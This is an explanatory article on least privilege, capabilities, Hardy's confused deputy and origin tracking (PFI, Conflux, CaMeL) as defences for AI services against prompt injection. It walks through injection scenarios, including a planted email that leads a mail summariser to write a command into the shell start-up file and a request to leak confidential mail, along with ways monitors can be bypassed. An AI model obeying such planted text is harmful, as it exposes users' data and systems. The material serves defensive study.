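# Least privilege and capability-based security as limits on what an AI service can do

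## Bounding an AI service by what it can reach

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a program should get only the access rights its job needs. Capability-based security is one way to build systems that follow this rule. Programs in these systems hold capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a resource and grant the right to use it. A program without the token for a file cannot access that file. Both ideas developed around the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s, which ran programs written by strangers side by side. Engineers now apply them to AI services. An AI service is a model, with its tools and surrounding software, that someone has set up to perform a stated task, such as answering customers' mail or repairing code.

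Developers can train the model to keep to that task. They can also restrict what the service can reach, so that a model that strays can do little harm. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) think most writing on the security of AI agents has concentrated on the model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, their survey, applies older computer-security ideas to models that use tools. How far access restrictions could replace trust in the model depends on the systems between the model and the outside world.

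### From text to action

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it can affect only its reader. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how such a model suggests steps and the user carries them out, opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email. With tools, software carries out these steps instead of the user.

Anthropic's developer guide for the Claude models, *How tool use works*, describes how a model uses tools through an application. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. The model replies with either ordinary text or a tool call, a structured request that names one of the tools and fills in its inputs. The application runs the requested operation, such as a database query or a file write, and sends the result back to the model as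 text. The model then makes another call or finishes. It never runs anything itself, and it receives only a tool's description and result, not the code behind it.

Ordinary software can refuse a model's request before it is carried out. Security engineers call the component that checks each attempted access, and allows or refuses it, a reference monitor. The monitor can be short and simple because it needs only a rule about which files the service may open and doesn't have to determine why the model requested one.

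Who can run the monitor depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and may run several searches before the application receives a response. The response lists the calls and their results, but the operations have usually finished by then, so a developer's own check can inspect the calls but not block them. The developer can choose whether to enable the tool, but otherwise relies mostly on Anthropic's controls to stop a bad call.

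Writing a separate connection for every calendar, database and code store would be slow, so in 2024 Anthropic introduced a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its maintainers counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes three kinds of program. A tool server offers tools, perhaps for searching one company's database. The host is the AI application that the user deals with. The host contains a separate client for each server, and each client carries messages between the host and its server.

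Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses a weather server as its running example. The client asks for a list of tools and receives one entry, "get_weather", with a one-line description and a note that it needs a location. The model produces a call with "New York" as the location, the client passes it on, and the server returns 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The server cannot read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history, asks the user for consent and enforces any security policy.

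The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification warns in its overview that tools amount to arbitrary code execution, and concedes that the protocol cannot itself enforce its safety principles. MCP standardises how a host connects to tools, but each host's developers have to build the safeguards.

### Prompt injection, and the difference between ability and access

The result of a tool call comes back to the model as text, in the same stream as the user's request. This allows prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the material it reads as instructions. An attacker might hide a line in a web page or an email telling the model to forward the user's files. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, recounts how EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker take data out in this way without any action by the user.

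No one has a complete fix for prompt injection, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects it to remain a residual risk that no product can fully remove. CyberScoop quoted the agency as saying that inside a language model "there's no distinction made between 'data' or 'instructions'". The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field, by sending the command and the data separately, but language models offer no such separation. OpenAI has also said that some prompt injection attacks on AI browsers will likely persist (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

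Forbidding a model to follow anything it finds along the way would not help either. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model has to learn how to use a tool from the tool's documentation, which comes from outside, and that a model asked to summarise one software issue may do well to notice a related issue and summarise both. An attack uses the same mechanism as this useful behaviour. It differs in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current systems are poor at establishing an instruction's source.

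Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's description of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase plays on the confused deputy, a program misled into using its own rights for someone who lacks them. The NCSC therefore advises designers to reduce the damage a successful attack can do, as well as its likelihood. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong thing to build it on.

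Reducing the damage requires distinguishing a model's ability, which is what it could do if it had the means, from its access, which is the means it has been given. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools for shell commands, file editing and desktop control, so the model calls those tools reliably. Every service built on Claude inherits that skill, but a translation service, for example, has no shell unless its developer includes one in its list of tools. Even if prompt injection changes what the model attempts, it cannot by itself add a tool to that list.

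### Three rules from 1975

The theory of guarding access is much older than AI models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder pictured an impenetrable wall around each object worth protecting, with a door and a guard who compares something he knows with something the visitor possesses. Their simplest example is a piece of hardware that holds two numbers, the lowest memory address a program may use and the count of addresses above it. Whenever the program refers to memory, the hardware checks that the address lies in this range, whether the program is well written, faulty or malicious. The program must not be able to change the two numbers, so another mechanism has to protect them.

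Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from experience with systems that had failed, and three of them matter most for AI services. Least privilege, the best known, means that each program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when an investigator suspects that a right has been misused.

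Under complete mediation, "every access to every object must be checked for authority". The checks have to cover start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the requester's authority may have lapsed since then.

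Under fail-safe defaults, a program starts with no access, and the rules list what it may do. The alternative is to allow everything and list the exceptions. Both kinds of list will contain mistakes. If someone leaves a needed right off a list of permissions, the program stops working and its user complains, but if someone leaves a dangerous act off a list of prohibitions, nothing seems wrong until an attacker finds the gap. MCP follows the principle in one place, its tool labels. A server may label a tool as read-only, for instance, and the maintainers direct clients to assume that a tool without labels may change or destroy things and may reach the outside world. Many servers ship without labels, however, and clients differ in how strictly they apply this assumption.

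### Rows and columns

An access matrix is a table of who may do what, with a row for each program or person and a column for each resource. Suppose an office runs two AI services, one that turns recordings of meetings into minutes and another that arranges meetings.

| | Recordings folder | Minutes folder | Staff calendar | Outgoing mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes service | read | read, write | none | none |
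| Scheduling service | none | none | read, write | send |
| Office manager | read, delete | read | read, write | send |

Real systems seldom store the whole table and instead split it by column or by row. The column under "Recordings folder" shows that the minutes service may read the folder and the office manager may read and delete. This column is an access control list when it is kept with the folder. The row beside "Minutes service" shows that the service may read the recordings and may read and write the minutes. This row is a capability list when it is kept with the service as a set of unforgeable tokens. Saltzer and Schroeder call the two designs list-oriented and ticket-oriented.

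Both systems use the same table, but a guard with a list has to establish who is calling and look up the name. A guard who takes tickets only has to examine the ticket, though the caller has to choose which one to show. To find out the most that the minutes service could do, an auditor needs its row of the table. In a ticket-oriented system, that row is what the service holds. In a list-oriented system, the auditor has to search the list on every object in the organisation, and forgetting a single folder makes the answer unreliable.

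In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documents, "capability" usually means a feature that a program supports, but the maintainers use the older security sense when they discuss tools that keep state between calls. A shopping tool, for example, might create a basket and return an identifier, which the model then passes along with each item. MCP's guidance is that when a server knows who is calling, the identifier is "a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's rights to the basket every time. On a server without a login, possession of the identifier is the only authorisation, so the maintainers advise making it too random to guess and having it expire.

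A matrix describes rights at one moment, but rights can change. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the problem with the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" If O'Hara's name is not on the file's list, one still has to check whether O'Hara can change the list, whether O'Hara can change the rule about who may change the list, and so on. The same problem arises for an AI service. If it can use a tool that issues new access keys, or read a file in which someone left a password, it can gain rights while running that were not in its row of the matrix.

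### Drexler's boundary argument

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) applied this way of thinking to advanced AI. Drexler expected general machine intelligence to take the form of many services, each doing bounded tasks, with no need for a single all-purpose agent. But people mostly cannot read the inner workings of deep learning systems, and Drexler thought it unwise to count on that changing. This raised the question of whether anyone could control a service without understanding how it works inside.

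Drexler argued that much of the control over an AI system comes from limits set at its boundary. A system cannot use information that it received neither in training nor in use. It can infer more from what it has, but only within limits. No one could deduce a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language, for example. A service also cannot complete a task that needs more time, computing power or memory than it has. Designers can keep memory separate in digital systems, so a service can perform one job and carry nothing over to the next. Limits at the boundary also constrain the parts inside a service. Even if those parts are opaque and communicate in a private code, none can pass on information that it lacks. Drexler held that these considerations apply to any hardware and at any level of intelligence.

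People can also monitor a system at its boundary, by watching which other services it calls, without decoding its internal states. A system that organises food production can be expected to call services for preparing and delivering food. If it calls a service for synthesising neurotoxins, someone should investigate.

Drexler also argued that developers who optimise a system for one task will remove its other skills, because skills take resources to build and run. On this view, an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle, and skills far from a system's task will be "reliably absent". A service would then lack both the access and the ability to do anything else.

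Narrow ability has largely ceased to limit AI services. Services in 2026 run on general models, and the model that translates a letter can also write programs and operate a shell. Drexler allowed that a translation service might draw on wide knowledge of the world, but the argument from cost wrongly predicted that its skills would be narrow. Developers evidently find it cheaper to rent one general model for many tasks than to train a narrow system for each. Limits on information have also weakened, because a general model has already learned from a vast amount of public text, and the developer of a service cannot undo that. The developer can still withhold what the service would receive in use, such as private files, passwords and the connection to the mail system. Access limits therefore have to provide some of the restriction that Drexler expected from narrow training. Drexler did not claim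 that any particular measure would be sufficient, and left the choice to experience.

### Two kinds of assurance

Suppose the office wants to be sure that its minutes service will not leak recordings. It could rely on tests in which people attack the model many times and count how often it resists. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its GPT-6 Sol model scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, which arrives in outside content. If 97.13% were the chance of resisting each of a series of independent attempts, the chance of at least one successful injection would be slightly above 50% after 24 attempts and about 95% after 100. Real attempts are not independent, and a successful injection need not lead to any damage, so this calculation is only an illustration. It does show why even a high score may be a poor basis for leaving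 a service alone with untrusted mail.

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model never to do something gives a statistical guarantee, which depends on the inputs and the surrounding context. If a guard refuses improper access requests 99% of the time, attackers will look for the remaining 1%, and they have search methods for finding inputs that look harmless and get through.

The office could instead work out the worst the service could do with its grant, the full set of access rights it was given for the task, if the model made the worst possible choices. With the row in the matrix above, a hijacked minutes service could read every recording and fill the minutes folder with nonsense. It could not send a recording by mail, because it has no right to send mail.

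Let *a* be a run of tool calls, *p*(*a* | *x*) the probability that the model produces that run when it reads input *x*, and *h*(*a*) the harm the run does. Testing the model estimates the average harm, Σ *p*(*a* | *x*) *h*(*a*), on the inputs that the testers thought to try. The access limit caps the harm at the maximum of *h*(*a*) over *A*, the set of runs that the monitor allows. A cleverer injection or a new version of the model changes *p* but not *A*, provided the monitor is sound.

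This is a real advantage, but auditors who know *A* must still work out the worst run in *A*, and a very able model might find a damaging combination of permitted calls that no auditor imagined. Drexler's claim that boundary controls hold at any level of intelligence is right about information and tools that are absent, but it is less reassuring about clever uses of the ones that are available.

The two assurances can work together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, assigns the continuing defence against prompt injection to the companies that build models, while those who deploy agents can add fixed controls such as least-privilege access and sandboxes, which are sealed environments for running programs. Whether the fixed controls deserve more trust than the model does is another matter, and it comes down to four conditions:

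1. Every effect passes a check outside the model.
2. The auditors know every right that the service can reach.
3. Each tool does only what it declares.
4. The grant is no wider than the task.

Requiring an outside check is another form of complete mediation, and it fails outright if an agent can act on the world by a route that bypasses the monitor. It can also fail if the monitor checks actions at the wrong level. For example, an agent using a web browser produces clicks and keystrokes, and a rule based on where the agent clicks can hardly distinguish reading a message from deleting it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe finding a level at which a check is both enforceable and meaningful as an open research problem.

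Knowing the rights requires following O'Hara's question to the end and looking at rights in combination. In a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the protocol's maintainers discussed what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the data and send it off. The safety of an email search tool therefore depends on what else the agent can do. Users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the danger comes from the combination, and auditing the servers one by one will not reveal it.

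The same maintainers warn that a server can label a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. A monitor that approves a call to a falsely labelled tool allows a different action from the one it checked. The specification requires clients to treat such labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. The labels can still help with decisions such as when to ask the user for confirmation, but the maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee.

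When a grant is wider than the task requires, the stated worst case may be true but intolerable. An office that gives the minutes service its entire file store, for example, can work out exactly what it stands to lose. This differs from the problem created when a route bypasses the monitor, a right goes unnoticed, or a tool misreports what it does, since any of these makes the stated worst case false. Even a grant that closely fits the task governs only permissions, the rights the service holds directly, and not what people and programs may do with its output.

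Matching permissions to a program's needs was easier when programs had fixed jobs. The developer of a phone app knows its purpose in advance and can choose its permissions accordingly, and others can inspect the code to see whether each permission is necessary. An agent gets its task as a sentence from the user, often a vague one, and the next sentence may call for different permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that by then the agent may already have untrusted text in its context. The secure option is to wipe the context before working out the new permissions, but the agent then loses everything it had learned about the task.

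## The confused deputy: Hardy's compiler

The NCSC's description of language models as "inherently confusable" deputies goes back to an accident at Tymshare, an American company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, dates the accident to about eleven years earlier and calls the account "nearly true", with only inessential details changed. A customer with no right to touch the company's billing records destroyed them through a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run.

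### The overwritten billing file

The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. Customers started it by typing "RUN (SYSX)FORT" and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler ran with the rights of whoever started it, so it could write this output wherever that customer could write.

Tymshare's engineers also changed the compiler to record, in a file called (SYSX)STAT, which language features people used. Ordinary customers could not write in SYSX, so the compiler needed its own permission to write there. The engineers gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to any file in its own directory.

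The same directory held the billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. One customer learned this name and typed it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the licence and opened the file. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

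The operating system checked the request and applied its rule correctly, but the rule depended only on which program made the request, not on who had chosen the file.

Hardy found a problem with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject any name in SYSX, but the directory did not yet have that name when the programmer wrote the output code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could reject only (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. This last repair is a list of prohibitions, which goes against the principle of fail-safe defaults.

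The output code was correct when its author wrote it, but it became wrong when the engineers granted the licence, even though they did not change the code. To foresee the problem, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The system's rules for opening files also kept growing, and they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s the last time Hardy wrote them down. Each clause that allowed a new kind of access opened holes in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke working ones.

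Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It needed the licence to write statistics and the customer's rights to write debugging output, but it could not indicate which of them a request relied on. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch "hats", selecting one of the two authorities before opening a file. A request to open (SYSX)BILL on the customer's authority would then correctly fail. But some applications soon needed more than two hats. The system also controlled things other than files, and nobody saw an obvious way to extend the call to them.

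### A token in place of a name

In Hardy's preferred solution, the compiler receives capabilities instead of file names. The operator who installs the compiler gives it a capability for the statistics file, and the customer who runs it passes a capability for the debugging output file. The compiler uses the operator's capability to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output. A customer who has no capability for the billing file therefore cannot make the compiler write debugging output to it by typing its name.

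This arrangement also reduces the compiler's access from all of SYSX to one file. That alone would have protected the billing records, but not the statistics in (SYSX)STAT. If the compiler still accepted file names, a customer could type that one and ruin the statistics, and the compiler's access to the file couldn't be removed because it needs that access to do its job. Least privilege limits the damage a deputy can do, but someone else may still direct how the deputy uses its remaining rights.

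Hardy was by then senior architect at Key Logic, the firm behind the capability-based operating system KeyKOS, so he was not neutral. The firm's engineers had feared that capabilities would fill most of the machine's storage, but according to Hardy, their systems were usually smaller than comparable ones based on access lists, because one mechanism replaced several.

### How programs obtain and pass references

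KeyKOS is an object-capability system. In such a system, a capability is a reference to an object, which may be a file, a device or another program. A program can act on an object only by sending a message through a reference it holds. Whoever sets up the program gives it some references. It can get others by creating new objects, which gives it references to them, or by receiving references from other programs. It cannot make a reference from a name or a guess, because the system keeps references separate from ordinary data.

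*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains the rule for passing references with three objects called Alice, Bob and Carol. To give Bob access to Carol, Alice must already hold a reference to Carol, and also one to Bob in order to send him the message. Passing references therefore cannot connect two groups of objects that start with no path between them. Designers use this fact for confinement, which means keeping a program from leaking what it receives.

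Someone who holds a right often wants to pass on only part of it, a practice called attenuation. Suppose an office manager who can read and delete meeting recordings wants an AI service to write up one of them. The manager creates an object that holds the full reference to that recording but forwards only read requests. The service receives a reference to this object, which blocks any request to delete. The service could wrap the object in another, more restrictive one and pass a reference to that to a helper, but neither the service nor the helper can turn a weaker reference back into a stronger one.

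Revocation uses the same technique. Miller and colleagues agree with critics that only the holder can discard a capability, but argue that the access it provides can still be revoked. Alice creates two linked objects, a forwarder and a switch, then gives Bob the forwarder and keeps the switch. Bob's messages travel through both to Carol. When Alice turns the switch off, it drops its reference to Carol, so Bob can still reach the forwarder but not Carol. If Bob has passed the forwarder to Ted, Ted loses access at the same time. Revocation cannot undo what has already happened, so Bob keeps whatever he has copied.

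### Why access lists and capabilities are not equivalent

Access lists and capability lists can record the same access matrix, but Miller and colleagues argue that the matrix leaves out how rights change and how programs refer to the things they use. They use the term "Equivalence Myth" for many researchers' belief that the two designs were equivalent.

With access lists, users refer to a file by a separate identifier, normally a file name, that carries no right to use the file, so anyone can type (SYSX)BILL. With capabilities, nobody can refer to a file without also holding the right to use it. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority" and point out that no access-list system can have it. Without it, one party can supply the name and another the right, and a deputy can combine the two by mistake, which is how Tymshare lost its billing file.

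A weaker property is "no ambient authority", which means that a program must select which right it is using. Ordinary Unix file permissions lack this property because a program asks to open a file by name and the system looks up what the program's account may do. *Capability Myths Demolished* compares this to a door that opens by itself whenever an authorized person walks up to it.

A system of keys removes ambient authority but keeps names separate from rights. A compiler could hold one key for its own records and accept another from the customer, and it would be safe as long as it used each key for its proper purpose. If it instead tried every key it held until one opened the file, the confused deputy problem would return. Miller and colleagues therefore say only that removing ambient authority makes a reliable deputy possible. When names and rights are inseparable, every request already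 includes the right it relies on, so ambient authority is also ruled out.

Access lists usually name user accounts, which only an administrator can create, so all the programs one person runs tend to share that person's rights. Capability systems instead distinguish each running program. This is useful for AI services because one user may start many tasks in a day that need different access.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved that the two designs differ in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They defined a small programming language and gave it two sets of rules. The access-control rules check each write as it happens, while the capability rules stop a program from obtaining a write reference that it may not use. Access control allows every run that the capability rules allow, but it also allows others. For example, a program that stores a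 forbidden reference without using it runs to the end under access control but halts under capabilities. They also narrowed the older claim, noting that only "no designation without authority" is impossible for access lists in principle, and that a determined designer could build the other properties into a list-based system.

### A mail summariser that also holds a shell

An AI service can be misused in much the same way as Hardy's compiler. Suppose a user asks a service to summarise the morning's mail and save the result. The service runs under the user's account and has tools for reading mail and writing files. A stranger has sent a message telling the reader to save all summaries in the file of commands that the shell runs at start-up, and to include a certain command. The model treats this as an instruction and uses the file tool to write to that file. The file system allows the write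 because the user's account has permission to change the file. The next time the user opens a terminal, the shell runs the stranger's command.

As at Tymshare, someone with no right to the file supplied its name, and the deputy supplied the right. But at Tymshare the attacker was the customer who ran the compiler, whereas the user of the mail service is the victim. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example closer to the original, in which an employee without access to the personnel database asks a service for everyone's salary, and the service fetches the figures with its own administrative rights.

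A capability design would start the service with a read reference to the morning's messages and a write reference to one new, empty file. The file tool would accept only references, so the stranger's file name would not give access to any file. The shell is harder to fit in because it runs any commands it is given with all the rights of the account. The designer would have to leave it out, which this task permits, or run it in a sandbox that contains only the files it needs.

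This design removes much of the danger. But suppose the user also wants the service to answer routine messages, and gives it a capability to send replies. A stranger can then write to ask that the service quote a confidential email in its reply. If the service complies, it uses a capability it properly holds, in a call the monitor properly allows.

The code of Hardy's compiler fixed in advance which token to use for each output. In an AI service, the model makes that choice while processing the attacker's text. Capabilities reduce the number of rights a hijacked model can misuse, but they still rely on the model to use each remaining right only for its intended purpose.

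### Confused deputies that capabilities do not stop

Before 2016, several researchers had suggested that capabilities rule out confused-deputy attacks. Rajani and colleagues found that nobody had defined what it meant for a program to be free of such attacks, so they supplied a definition. They consider a program with a gap where an attacker may put any code, and a set of memory locations the attacker wants to change. Each location has an owner, and code may write to a location only if it runs with at least the owner's level of trust.

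Let *V*(*r*, *c*) be the value in location *r* after the program has finished with the attacker's code *c* in the gap. The program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every *c* and every location *r* in the set, at least one of these conditions holds:

- No control: *V*(*r*, *c*′) = *V*(*r*, *c*) for any other attacker code *c*′ with which the program finishes.
- Direct write: some attacker code, running alone with only the attacker's rights, could have put *V*(*r*, *c*) into *r*.

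A confused deputy attack requires an attacker who has some control over a location but could not have written the value there directly.

Hardy's compiler fails this test with access control, because a customer can put two different results in the billing file by compiling two different programs, even though they can't write to that file directly. It passes with capabilities, because the customer needs a write reference to a file to direct output there, and under the capability rules they can hold one only for a file they may already write to.

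In the counterexample, a trusted program copies the contents of location *r*′ into location *r*. The attacker may write to *r*′ but not to *r*. If the attacker puts 42 in *r*′, the program writes 42 to *r*, and if the attacker puts 41 there, the program writes 41. So the attacker controls what *r* contains, even though it could not have written either number there alone. Both conditions fail, although the attacker never passed the deputy a reference. The deputy held the reference to *r* from the beginning and used it for its proper purpose. Rajani and colleagues call this implicit designation, and compare it to SQL injection, in which the deputy is a web server with rights to a database. Quoting confidential text in a reply to a stranger is the same kind of failure, except that the data flows outwards.

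In a subtler variant, the attacker chooses which value the trusted program writes but doesn't supply the value. The program's own code contains both numbers, 41 and 42, and it writes one or the other depending on a yes-or-no flag that the attacker can set.

Rajani and colleagues then proved that capabilities stop every attack if neither the trusted code nor the initial memory contains a write reference to any location in the set that the attacker cannot write directly. In effect, the deputy may hold no sensitive rights, which they admit makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. *DelegateGuard (2026)* reports a related limit for AI services that hand parts of a task to one another. Attenuated capabilities provably block several attacks, including reuse of a revoked right. But if an attacker can observe a destination that the service is allowed to write to, a capability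 monitor that ignores the content and quantity of the data cannot prevent a leak through that destination.

### Tracking where data came from

The copying program goes wrong because of where the number came from, which a capability does not record. Rajani and colleagues therefore went back to ordinary access control and added labels. Each value is labeled with the least trusted party whose data went into it. When code tries to write a value to a location, the system refuses if the value's label is less trusted than the location's owner. The 42 from *r*′ has the attacker's label, so the system blocks the write to *r*.

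Labels that follow only copied values miss the attacker's influence in the program with the flag, since both 41 and 42 come from trusted code. The full version also keeps a label for the current point in the program, which records whose data affected whether this line runs. When the program branches on the attacker's flag, this label drops to the attacker's level, and the system refuses writes to trusted locations until the branch ends. Rajani and colleagues proved that using both kinds of label prevents confused-deputy attacks in every program in their language. The table gives their verdicts on four small programs. "No guarantee" means that the method's proof does not cover the program.

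| Program | Attack possible? | Access control | Capabilities | Labels on copied values | Labels on values and branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller chooses the output file | yes | allows it | stops it | stops it | stops it |
| Trusted code copies the caller's value | yes | allows it | no guarantee | stops it | stops it |
| Caller's flag selects the value written | yes | allows it | no guarantee | no guarantee | stops it |
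| Code copies less trusted data to a more trusted place, with no attacker involved | no | runs | runs | blocks it | blocks it |

The last row shows the drawback of tracking, which blocks harmless programs because their data has the wrong origin. Following branches also makes it slower. A useful system also needs exceptions. Tymshare's customers, for example, properly influenced their own bills, since a longer program cost more to compile. Rajani and colleagues handle this by letting the programmer endorse a piece of code, which exempts it from both the check and the definition. The theorem does not guarantee that the programmer endorsed the right piece.

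### Prompt Flow Integrity

Researchers have applied this idea to AI services. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, finds that recent defences increasingly treat the safety of tool calls as a question of information flow. However, labels are harder to apply in a language model than in an ordinary program, where each line shows which values go into the result. In a model, every word of the input can affect every word of the output. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) adds that a model has no explicit branches to follow, and that models routinely paraphrase, summarise and translate an attacker's text, so a search for copied strings will miss it.

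*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a system, PFI, that avoids this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that holds the rights. PFI runs a trusted agent, which reads the user's request and may use all the tools, and an untrusted agent, which reads material from outside and has no tools by default.

Suppose the user asks for the date and location of a conference to be emailed to a colleague. The trusted agent calls a web search. PFI stores the page it finds in a table and gives the trusted agent only a label, such as #DATA1. The trusted agent asks the untrusted agent to extract a date and a location from #DATA1. The untrusted agent reads the page and answers, and PFI replaces the answers with new labels, #DATA2 and #DATA3. The trusted agent then writes an email containing these labels, and PFI substitutes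 the real text just before sending. If the page contained an instruction to delete the user's files, only the untrusted agent would read it.

This deals with planted instructions, but the date could still be false or the page could contain a phishing link. PFI therefore alerts the user whenever untrusted data is about to enter an operation that the untrusted agent could not perform itself, such as sending the email or giving the user a final answer. A different alert covers tasks such as "find the installation guide and follow it", where the trusted agent has to follow instructions from a web page. PFI shows the user the text and its source, and passes the text to the trusted agent only if the user approves.

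Kim and colleagues tested PFI with four commercial models from 2024. They used the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging work, after changing ten of them to draw on untrusted data. They added 19 tasks that use a shell, 14 of which they wrote themselves. The attacks included planted instructions and planted falsehoods, such as phishing links, that contained no instructions. With GPT-4o and no defence, at least one attack succeeded on 81% of the AgentDojo tasks and on all of the shell tasks. With PFI, no attack succeeded against any of the four models.

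PFI also lowered the share of AgentDojo tasks the services completed, from 81% to 62% with GPT-4o and by 15 to 18 percentage points with the other three models. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that failed only under PFI and attributed about three quarters of the failures to the trusted agent's mishandling of untrusted data, mostly through invalid use of the labels. Newer models might make fewer of these mistakes. PFI also took 63% longer on AgentDojo and roughly three times as long on the shell tasks.

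The figure of zero may overstate PFI's protection, because Kim and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if PFI alerted the user, whatever the user might then have done. PFI raised about 1.5 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.1 for a system that asks about every tool call. They report no false alarms, but they define an alarm as correct whenever untrusted data reaches a privileged operation, even if the data is harmless. They acknowledge that a user who sees many such alerts may start approving them without reading them.

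The result also depends on a hand-written list of trusted origins. In the tests, this list included every website ending in .gov or .edu, so an attacker who could plant text on any university's page would have bypassed the separation. PFI removes the need to trust the model to resist injected instructions, but requires trust in the list of origins and in the user's willingness to keep reading alerts.

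### Successors in 2026

An alert about every email that quotes a web page is imprecise. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) track the origin of each part of a tool call separately, so that a web page can supply an email's text but not its recipient. On the three strongest of the five models they tested, this method blocked every AgentDojo attack and completed 38% to 46% of the ordinary tasks. CaMeL, an earlier design that also keeps the planning model away from untrusted text, blocked every attack too but completed only 29% to 31% of the tasks.

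The weak point is labelling the origins. When Fan and colleagues had software infer them automatically on 20 real MCP tools, it was right 77.4% of the time, and it used a language model to decide the ambiguous cases. A rule that ignores the model's judgement is less reassuring when another model produces some of the labels the rule depends on.

The system in *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) permits an action only if the set of people whose information influenced it is known and not empty, and everyone in that set has permission for the action under the organisation's existing access rules. For example, if Ava asks a service to update a customer record with a status taken from Ben's report, the update goes ahead only if both Ava and Ben may update customer records.

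*Conflux* also proves that a rule for permitting actions must take the text's origin into account. The proof compares two runs in which the model sees exactly the same text, but the text's author is entitled to the resulting action in only one. A fixed rule that uses only the text must decide both runs the same way, so it either permits a forbidden action or refuses an allowed one. A model that was better at reading would have the same problem, because the text doesn't contain the information it needs.

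The proof that *Conflux* blocks every such escalation assumes that the system has correctly recorded everyone who influenced the model. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt say that their AgentDojo runs only read data, so the runs offer no evidence about defending actions that change something. The rule is also so severe that, applied strictly, it would stop the mail summariser from saving a summary of a stranger's message unless the stranger had permission to write to the user's file.

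Capabilities and origin tracking can also be used together. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the path that data has taken into each tool call, and separately checks the call's effects against capabilities derived from the user's request. Over eight benchmarks, the system had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14, while its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an undefended agent. When the researchers removed the parts one at a time, they found that most of the gain in security came from the capability check on effects. This is consistent with the theorem about capabilities, because most benchmark attacks attempt something the user never requested, and a narrow grant is enough to stop those. The version they tested is also looser than the one they proved sound, since it can restore a call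 that the path check has blocked.

Tracking is easy to get subtly wrong, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows with CaMeL. CaMeL has a model write a program from the user's request, then runs the program and labels its data. Suppose the program sets a flag called "rich" to true, and later sets it to false on a branch that runs only if the bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that branch and leaves the flag unchanged, so CaMeL never labels the flag secret. The program can then email an outsider whenever the flag is true, which reveals that the balance is high. This leak resembles the one in the 41-or-42 program, except that here the information escapes through a line that did not run. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, acknowledges that its system inherits the flaw.

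Garby and colleagues responded with a programming language for AI services in which every value carries a label. They also gave a computer-checked proof that untrusted data cannot influence trusted results except where the program explicitly endorses it. They built an agent in this language and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, it completed 75% of the tasks, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its policies switched on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

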